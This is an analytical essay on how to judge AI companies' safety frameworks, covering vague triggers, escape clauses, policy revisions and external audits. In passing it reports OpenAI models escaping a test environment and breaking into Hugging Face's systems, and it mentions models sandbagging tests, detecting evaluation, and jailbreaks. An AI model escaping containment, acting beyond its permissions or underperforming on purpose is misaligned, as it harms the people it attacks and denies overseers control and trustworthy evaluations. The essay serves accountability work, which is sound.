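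The company would also take on legal risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because it is easier to prove that a precise one was broken.

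The public also loses protection, because the new sentence covers only hacking, while the Seoul sentence covered every severe risk. A company that replaced the broad promise with the narrow one would no longer be promising anything about biological weapons. It would do better to keep the Seoul sentence as a statement of purpose and write a precise promise beneath it for each danger.

### Wordings that fail

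Undefined adjectives are the most common fault. The Seoul commitments never say what makes a risk "severe", although companies can define the word when they want to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on its most dangerous models, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to satisfy new laws, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. An accident that killed 500 people would meet the later definition but might not meet the earlier one, and a Seoul signatory could choose either. Terms that sound technical may be just as vague. OpenAI describes the cyberattack tiers in its governance framework as "measurable thresholds", but the middle tier begins where a model gives small organisations "substantial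 capability uplift".

A statement that a company "may" do something cannot be breached, because it also allows the company to do nothing. METR's collection includes a framework from Elon Musk's company xAI, which outlines thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that its internal safety group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion. Wording can be too weak to breach even when it includes a specific number. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that "we aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes" of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. An alert after two hours would miss that target but would not breach the statement, because OpenAI only said what it aimed to do.

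Other commitments leave the measure to be developed later. The Preparedness Framework identifies long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, as an area for research. OpenAI wrote that it would decide how this category should affect its governance "as this category matures", but nobody can say when a category has matured. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, also put off the details but tied them to an event, promising to develop detailed tests of dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. Releasing such a model without the tests would break the promise, though Magic could still dispute whether the model was "frontier".

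The hardest fault to spot is a trigger that depends on the author's belief. The Seoul companies agreed to continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. OpenAI promised independent testing of its models "if we deem" that a release warrants deeper tests, and only "when available and feasible". Many sentences depend on belief without mentioning it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer exposed several by adding the missing words in braces, so that Google DeepMind's "models that pose risks of severe harm" became "models that {we assess to} pose risks of severe harm". A reader can do the same with any trigger that requires a judgement.

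A company can only act on what it knows, so its commitments will always depend partly on what it believes. But it can specify beforehand what evidence will be enough. "If the model solves 60 tasks" and "if we judge the model dangerous" both rely on the company's own testing, but only with the first can an outsider know what result should have made the company stop.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

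In February 2026, a disagreement over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework led to a complaint under California law. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas, including cybersecurity. When OpenAI introduced this version, it described the levels as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments".

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. At that level, its framework requires several safeguards, including protection against the model itself deceiving or sabotaging its developers (misalignment) wherever OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without that protection. Since SB 53 requires companies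 to follow their published frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had probably broken the law.

OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

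The framework's list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which supports the Midas Project's reading. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the neighbouring column of the table, where OpenAI explained why High cyber capability is dangerous. Someone who reads the safeguard as a response to that particular danger could reasonably apply the condition to the safeguard too. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI listed "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it might use to show that it had guarded against a misaligned model. This suggests that low autonomy was something for the company to argue in a formal report on its safeguards, not a reason to skip the report. On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the words better, though OpenAI's may be what the drafters intended.

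The clairvoyant could not have settled the matter, because even knowing everything the model could do and every safeguard in place, she would still have to ask which column governed the other.

OpenAI's reading still leaves a breach hard to recognise, because it depends on the word "autonomy". The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The evidence in its report was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage cyberattacks, but OpenAI wrote that the model's success in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy reliably.

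OpenAI also reported that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be enough for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. So if the stricter reading was right, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had met the requirement.

Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project similarly argued that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before relying on them. OpenAI published its clarification together with the model whose release depended on it.

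The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the complaint seems to have followed. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which it now offers as its framework under California law. In it, OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control over a model "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as a voluntary policy.

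The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that the models had apparently worked alone for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But one way to reach that level is to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified.

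OpenAI applied the Critical label soon afterwards to a different model, Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the designation and stated that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient for release. The company had paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. Whether this amounted to a "halt" depends on what the word covers, and on whether the duty began when Astra reached the threshold or when OpenAI concluded that it had. The wording would have allowed the company to finish the safeguards before the assessment, even if it actually reached its conclusion as quickly as it honestly could.

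The Midas Project has since also complained that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. That complaint should be easier to settle, because people can see whether a document exists. In November, the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state presented it as a case about cybersecurity incidents, so the court may never decide what the framework required in February.

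### Can a promise be precise too early?

Companies often defend vague wording by arguing that nobody yet knows what to measure. METR quotes Microsoft as saying that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing. This defence has some merit, because a company that sets the wrong numerical threshold may spend years obeying it while the real danger lies elsewhere.

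Thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, show both the appeal of a number and the trouble with it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. For a standard language model, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

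where N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the Californian line. With 17 trillion fragments it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ and crosses it. The developer can do this sum before training starts, and few thresholds pass the clairvoyance test so easily.

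Compute is only a rough measure of what models can do, which is what people worry about. OpenAI noted in the Preparedness Framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A fixed compute threshold would miss a dangerous model built that way. Collman and colleagues criticised a similar trigger in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. They wrote that nobody knew how often a company had to test to catch every important change. An increase of one and a half times might be enough to produce a dangerous ability.

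A number can also become less informative because people use it. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". To stay under a compute threshold, a developer could stop training just below it or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A company may be tempted to score low on tests of dangerous abilities, which it can do by testing half-heartedly. The remedy is to use the number to trigger a closer look, never as proof of safety. OpenAI used its three cyber tests roughly this way in February. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all of them, and OpenAI added safeguards although it was not certain that the model was dangerous. The dispute was about autonomy, for which there was no threshold.

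In a 1992 article, the legal economist Louis Kaplow gave a more general account of when precision is worth the effort. He distinguished rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because legislators decide in advance what is too fast, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time somebody has to figure out what it requires. Kaplow concluded that rules make sense for conduct that occurs often and in similar forms, and standards for rare or varied conduct.

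By Kaplow's argument, a company should have rules for publishing results and testing models, because it does both at every release. OpenAI noted in its Preparedness Framework that it was deploying models more often than ever. A standard may suit a company's response to a danger that nobody has met before. But Kaplow assumes that a court will decide what the standard requires, and no court does this for a voluntary policy. Anyone who wants to keep a loose standard in such a policy should therefore ask for a named outsider to apply it.

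If a measure does not exist yet, the author can still say exactly what will happen until it does. OpenAI could have written: "By 1 March 2026 we will publish a test for long-range autonomy. Until then, we will treat every model with High cyber capability as having it." The company already knew enough to write this. Its framework takes the same approach to models that deliberately underperform on tests. If OpenAI cannot overcome that problem, it is supposed to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's abilities.

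### Should companies put numbers on risk?

Collman and colleagues want much more precision than this. They wrote in a series of personal views published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none provided for putting probabilities on anything. In their view a company should publish its estimate of the total risk it is creating, how reliable it expects its safeguards to be, how much risk it is willing to accept, and how it arrived at the figures. (SaferAI, a non-profit that scores companies' frameworks, also looks for quantified limits on risk.)

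The numbers could be criticised as invented, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a figure such as 0.3 per cent could make a guess look like a measurement. Collman and colleagues accepted that the figure might be a guess but wanted it published anyway, so that others could challenge it. They pointed to NASA, which frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure.

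After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers' figure was close to an invention, but because it was a number, people could compare it with the engineers' figure and with what happened. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39 per cent if the engineers had been right.

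That comparison needed 135 flights. Nobody can check a company's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this way, because there will be no series of trials. The estimate can still reveal inconsistency, for example if the company accepts a higher risk from its models than it says is tolerable. A company can also tie a promise to its estimate, such as "we will stop if our published estimate exceeds 1 per cent", but if it makes the estimate itself, it can avoid stopping by keeping the figure below 1 per cent.

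Forecasts of smaller and more frequent failures would be more useful, because events can prove them badly wrong. In its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI judged one remaining risk acceptable, mainly because it expected outsiders to find it "challenging" to discover universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. The same report records that the UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI could have forecast a 90 per cent chance that no outside team would find another in under 100 hours of work during the next six months. Even a guess would have been enough to start with. After twenty such forecasts, outsiders would know how far to trust the company's judgement about dangers that nobody can test.

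## Checking for escape clauses and later revisions

A company can word a promise clearly enough for the clairvoyant to judge and still include an escape clause, which lets it avoid the commitment without breaking it. Suppose the policy containing the 30-day pledge ends with "The chief executive may extend any deadline above." The company could publish its results a year late and point to the extension. Escape clauses often appear far from the promises they weaken, so a reader should search the whole document, including footnotes and appendices, for words like "unless", "may adjust" and "where feasible", and then read the rules for amending the document.

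### What an exception removes

Adding a condition to a promise shrinks the set of events that would break it. Compare "if a model is dangerous, we will stop" with "if a model is dangerous and no rival has a similar one, we will stop". Writing D for "the model is dangerous", N for "no rival has a similar one" and S for "we stop", the two promises are

D → S and (D ∧ N) → S.

A company that promises to stop work on a dangerous model breaks its promise if it carries on. If it adds "unless a rival has a similar model", it breaks the promise only by carrying on when no rival has one. If there is always such a rival, the company keeps the promise whatever it does. An exception therefore weakens a promise more if it applies often, and more still if the company decides when it applies. A clause that suspends testing deadlines after an earthquake is harmless, because earthquakes are rare and everyone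 can tell when one has happened.

Some exceptions depend only on what the company's leaders decide. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, allowed the company's leadership to reject the advice of the internal group that reviews dangerous models. The group's advice therefore does not limit what the company can do, though this isn't a fault in itself, since somebody has to make the final decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, makes one exception harder to use by requiring more approvals. The chief executive and one other official normally approve each report on the risks of the company's models. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent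 body that helps choose the board.

Companies also claim exceptions after the fact. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project writes that xAI adopted a threshold in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replied that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

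A milder kind of exception lets a company depart from a commitment if it reports doing so. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest risk report, or else to track and report noteworthy deviations. Failing to report a noteworthy deviation would still break this promise.

A power to amend the policy has much the same effect on every promise in it. Anthropic's board must approve each new version, but the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. It could therefore drop a requirement and, later that day, release a model that would have violated it. When a company can change a promise at any time, it has committed only to announcing the change before it does what the promise ruled out. That commitment has some value, but a reader may have thought the company was promising more. A notice period would help, such as "Changes take effect 90 days after we publish them,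 and do not apply to any model already in training."

### Lakatos on revising a theory

Frequent revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith, since scientists also revise their theories when predictions fail. In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that we should judge a series of theories as a whole rather than each theory alone. When a prediction fails, scientists keep a few central ideas, which he called the hard core, and adjust the surrounding assumptions, which he called the protective belt. For followers of Newton, the hard core was the laws of motion and gravity.

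Lakatos called a revision progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them come true. A series of theories degenerates if each revision only explains away the latest failure. The astronomers who explained the path of Uranus by predicting Neptune made a progressive revision, because their calculations showed where to point a telescope. If they had instead decided that Newton's laws did not apply to Uranus, they would have saved the theory by leaving fewer observations that could refute it.

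One revision is often too little to go on. Lakatos imagined an astronomer who explains a planet's odd path by an unseen planet, then explains the failure to find it by a cloud of dust, and then explains the failure to find the cloud by a magnetic field that disturbed the instruments. Each guess is testable and sounds reasonable. Only the series, in which no guess is ever confirmed, gives a reason for doubt. A reader should therefore look at a policy's whole version history. (Lakatos set no time limit on this. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit can't tell anyone when to give up on a theory.)

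The hard core of a safety policy might be "we will not build a model whose dangers we cannot control", and its belt would be the tests, thresholds and deadlines that put this into practice. A developer can adjust the belt, for example by replacing a poor test with a better one, and still have the same policy. If it removes the core, it has a different policy, even if the title stays the same.

Lakatos's standard is too strict for promises in one respect. A scientist has no good reason to prefer a theory that merely forbids less, but a company may find that it promised something pointless or harmful. It can then fairly loosen the promise, as long as it admits doing so.

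### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older versions matched capability levels with the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. Firstpost described this commitment as a duty to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outran the company's safety controls. The main changes since then are below.

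| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between full rounds of testing | Three months | Six months (October 2024) |
| Evidence that a model is below a threshold | Tests specified in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far enough below it (October 2024) |
| Insiders whom the security standard need not stop | Only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All sophisticated or state-compromised insiders (May 2025) |
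| A very capable model without adequate safeguards | Pause | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals (February 2026) |
| Who sees unredacted risk reports | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees (July 2026) |

The longer testing interval came after a missed deadline. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted four shortfalls under the old policy, including finishing its latest evaluations three days late. It said that the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. That may be true, but a three-day delay does not clearly justify adding three months to the interval. The same update also made the policy stricter in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research.

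The change on insiders took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic first applied that security standard, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The company argued that too few employees could steal a model to make much difference to the risks in question.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the general commitment to pause.

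In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that AI probably caused.

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
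- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless. If a close rival is secretive, Anthropic may never have the evidence that would make either promise apply, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking that commitment. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would not trigger either delay. For that danger, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones.

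In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and on barriers to releasing models. This is mostly right about releases but not about reporting. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and anyone could notice if one were missing. It must also commission an outside check of its procedures roughly once a year. The company has replaced most of its limits on what it may build with stricter duties to describe what it has built. Anthropic calls this the third version of its policy, but by Lakatos's standard it is a different policy.

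Anthropic explained the change openly in the policy's introduction and in a separate post. But the changelog at the end of the policy has eleven headed items for version 2.0 and only two sentences for version 3.0, one of which refers readers to the post. Anthropic's web page offers marked-up comparisons for several minor updates but not for the rewrite, where readers most needed one.

California law did not prevent Anthropic from revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher reported that Anthropic had published a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect, so the policy stayed voluntary.

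### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that the first version barred OpenAI from releasing a model above medium risk, and that version 2 made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary. Version 2 allows OpenAI to release models with High capability if it judges their safeguards sufficient.

Critics also objected to a new clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

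The public acknowledgement is the only one of these conditions that an outsider could easily catch OpenAI breaking. OpenAI would have broken it if it cited a rival to justify weaker safeguards and was later found to have weakened them months earlier without telling anyone. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own judgement, including its judgement of safeguards inside another company.

OpenAI will also be able to use the clause more often than it first appears. A developer a few months behind may eventually release a model with almost any dangerous ability, and some developers use weak safeguards. If each company promised only to be more careful than the rival that had just lowered its standards, the least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone. Still, OpenAI's clause is better than an unwritten exception, because OpenAI published it before needing it and outsiders can check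 whether the company announced its use.

### Google DeepMind and the July 2026 review

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the framework with Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and reported that all three companies had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards fell short. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments by the summer of 2026.

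Google DeepMind also extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The newer version covers more dangers but requires less when one appears, so Popper's comparison cannot rank the versions as a whole. Readers have to compare them clause by clause, and the clause on pausing became weaker.

Another clause requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reported that in February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. The first answer would have created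 an exception for updates that use "the same underlying model", although the clause as quoted refers to performance.

NPR reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute's index had found that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies: Robert Trager, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Sneha Revanur, Yi Zeng, Stuart Russell and David Krueger. They graded only the areas they knew, chose their own weights for the indicators, and kept their individual grades confidential. The institute averaged the grades.

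Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The review found that all of these except xAI had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. No company scored higher than C+ overall.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. That is a good reason to treat the letter grades with caution, since a panel with other views might have graded more generously. It matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a policy. The panel's claim that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" would need evidence that other companies changed their policies because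 Anthropic did.

### The reasons companies give

Companies say some of their early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more. It later decided that the level of ability it had first considered did not call for stronger safeguards. It also said its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. These are reasonable grounds for adjusting the protective belt.

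The argument from competition is more far-reaching, because it would justify giving up the core. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument depends on the predictions that the company would lose its position if it paused and that the world is safer with the company near the front. Anthropic attached no date or measure to either prediction, and acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

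Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. According to Firstpost, it explained the change by citing increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. Both may be true, but they are reasons the promise had become harder to keep, not new evidence about which safeguards work.

Promises that depend on rivals also have a logical weakness. If every company promises to use strong safeguards provided all its competitors do, they can all keep the promise by using none. Somebody has to move first, or a government has to make them all move together. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. Neither company committed to moving first, and the proposals did not define what would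 start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a better argument for loosening it. Gallagher reported him as saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could mean a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if he is right that the pressure existed, a strict promise can make the measurements it depends on less reliable.

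This argument leads to a testable prediction. If the old policy discouraged honesty, we would expect Anthropic to admit to dangerous abilities in its models more readily in its new risk reports than in its older ones. Lakatos would have counted that in the revision's favour. The company could also have reduced the pressure without dropping the promise by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

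### A test for fair revision

Three questions can help a reader to separate an honest correction from a way out.

1. Did the company announce the change before the old text required anything of it? Once a company knows that a rule will delay its next model, it can no longer judge the rule impartially.
2. Did it log the change with its reasons? If the log names the old wording, the new wording and the evidence, outsiders can check whether the reason holds up.
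3. Does the new text still forbid something that the company might otherwise do? If it doesn't, the company has withdrawn the promise.

| Revision | Before the trigger? | Logged with reasons? | What the new text forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | No, after a missed deadline | Yes | Going more than six months without a full round of testing |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Using the clause without saying so |
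| Anthropic exempts more insiders, May 2025 | Yes, by eight days | Yes | Leaving models open to the other attackers the standard covers |
| Anthropic drops its general pause, February 2026 | Yes, by its own assessment | Yes, mostly in a separate post | Going ahead in two narrow situations, and failing to publish risk reports |

The removal of Anthropic's pause commitment passes the tests of timing and logging, even though it loosened the policy most. The company usually sees a trigger coming before anyone else does, and can rewrite the rule before the trigger is reached. A reader should therefore also ask how close the trigger was when the rule changed. A change made two weeks after a company reports difficulty ruling out a threshold deserves more suspicion than one made two years before such a report. The 90-day notice period would make this easier to judge.

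A revision can pass this test and still be unwise. A company could openly and promptly replace a good rule with a worse one, and readers would then have to argue about the merits of the new rule.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Companies do sometimes slow down when their own frameworks require it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the company's Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and put its largest training run on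 hold.

OpenAI began the pause before formally rating Astra Critical, when it only suspected that the model had reached the threshold. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

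It is harder to tell whether the framework caused the pause. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and on 18 August OpenAI gave both that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. A company with no framework might also have slowed down after such an embarrassment. But in its 7 August announcement, OpenAI relied on the framework's definition of Critical, said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and did not invoke the clause about rivals. The framework probably affected at least the timing and the public explanation. It did not require OpenAI to get anyone else's permission to resume.

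The framework also left OpenAI to design much of the pause as it went along. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August, OpenAI had to decide which work to stop and what protections would be enough to restart it.

On 18 August, eleven days after its announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The rewrite fails the first question in the test because it came after the old rule had begun to constrain the company. It could still be progressive in Lakatos's sense if it specified which work must stop at the Critical level and what evidence would allow that work to resume. If it only raised the threshold, OpenAI could build another model like Astra without having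 to pause.

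## Checking who would see a breach and what would follow

A company can leave the wording of a clear promise unchanged and still break it where nobody outside is looking. For example, a company might promise, "We will run version 2 of the ABC hacking test on every model before our own staff use it." Staff use new models on the company's own computers, and the public may hear nothing about a model until its release.

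For each promise with a breach condition, a reader can ask who outside the company would first learn of a breach, and how. For the 30-day pledge, anyone could find out by counting the days. For the hacking test, it might be an auditor who reads the company's logs, or a journalist who hears from an employee. If the reader can't think of anyone, the company may still be keeping its word, but readers have to take that on trust. Whoever sees the breach must also be free to talk about it, and the company must have something to lose when they do.

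### From verifiable claims to frontier audits

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that published principles were not enough for outsiders to hold a developer to account. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable claims that others can assess using evidence. They proposed ten ways to produce that evidence, including outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of accidents and precise measurement of computing power. Most of these have to be in place before anyone alleges a breach. For example, nobody can check a promise to limit training compute unless someone has measured the compute used.

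*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and new co-authors, grades audits on four levels of assurance. These range from a time-limited look at particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists the records an outsider needs to check different kinds of safety claim. If a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, a reader needs the testing protocol, the threshold for "dangerous", the reasons for that threshold and the range of questions the testers asked. Companies almost never publish the protocol or the reasons. The claims with the greatest consequences are therefore often the hardest to check, since researchers usually release code and data for ordinary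 machine learning results.

Some of these records are dangerous to publish, so Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed three tiers for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors publish the records if they safely can, and otherwise show them to confidential reviewers. If they can do neither, they may still mention the claim but may not use it to justify a release. This last rule also works for promises. When a company says that it complied but can show the proof to nobody, a reader should record the promise as unverified.

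### What each level of access can check

An assessor who can only query a finished model learns how it behaves but very little about what the company did. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mainly this way. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. A small amount of extra information from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress.

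Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why better tests of the finished model would not be enough. Some of the worst dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argued that final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It said it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion, but one need not trust Apollo to accept the three reasons.

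Documents reveal more about conduct. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For another review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages that were left out of the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An assessor with this material can notice if a company tells the public one thing and its managers another, but still depends on what somebody chose to write down.

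METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Access | A promise the assessor could check | What could still hide a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
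| Public documents | "We will publish our results within 30 days" | Anything that happens inside the company | Any reader |
| Questions to a finished model | "The released model will refuse to write computer viruses" | A model that behaves better under test | METR on Claude Mythos 5 |
| Unredacted documents and answers | "Our public report will leave out nothing except trade secrets" | Facts that nobody wrote down | METR on Anthropic's sabotage report |
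| Internal models | "We will not use a model internally if it fails the ABC test" | Models the company did not offer, and changes after the visit | METR's pilot with four companies |
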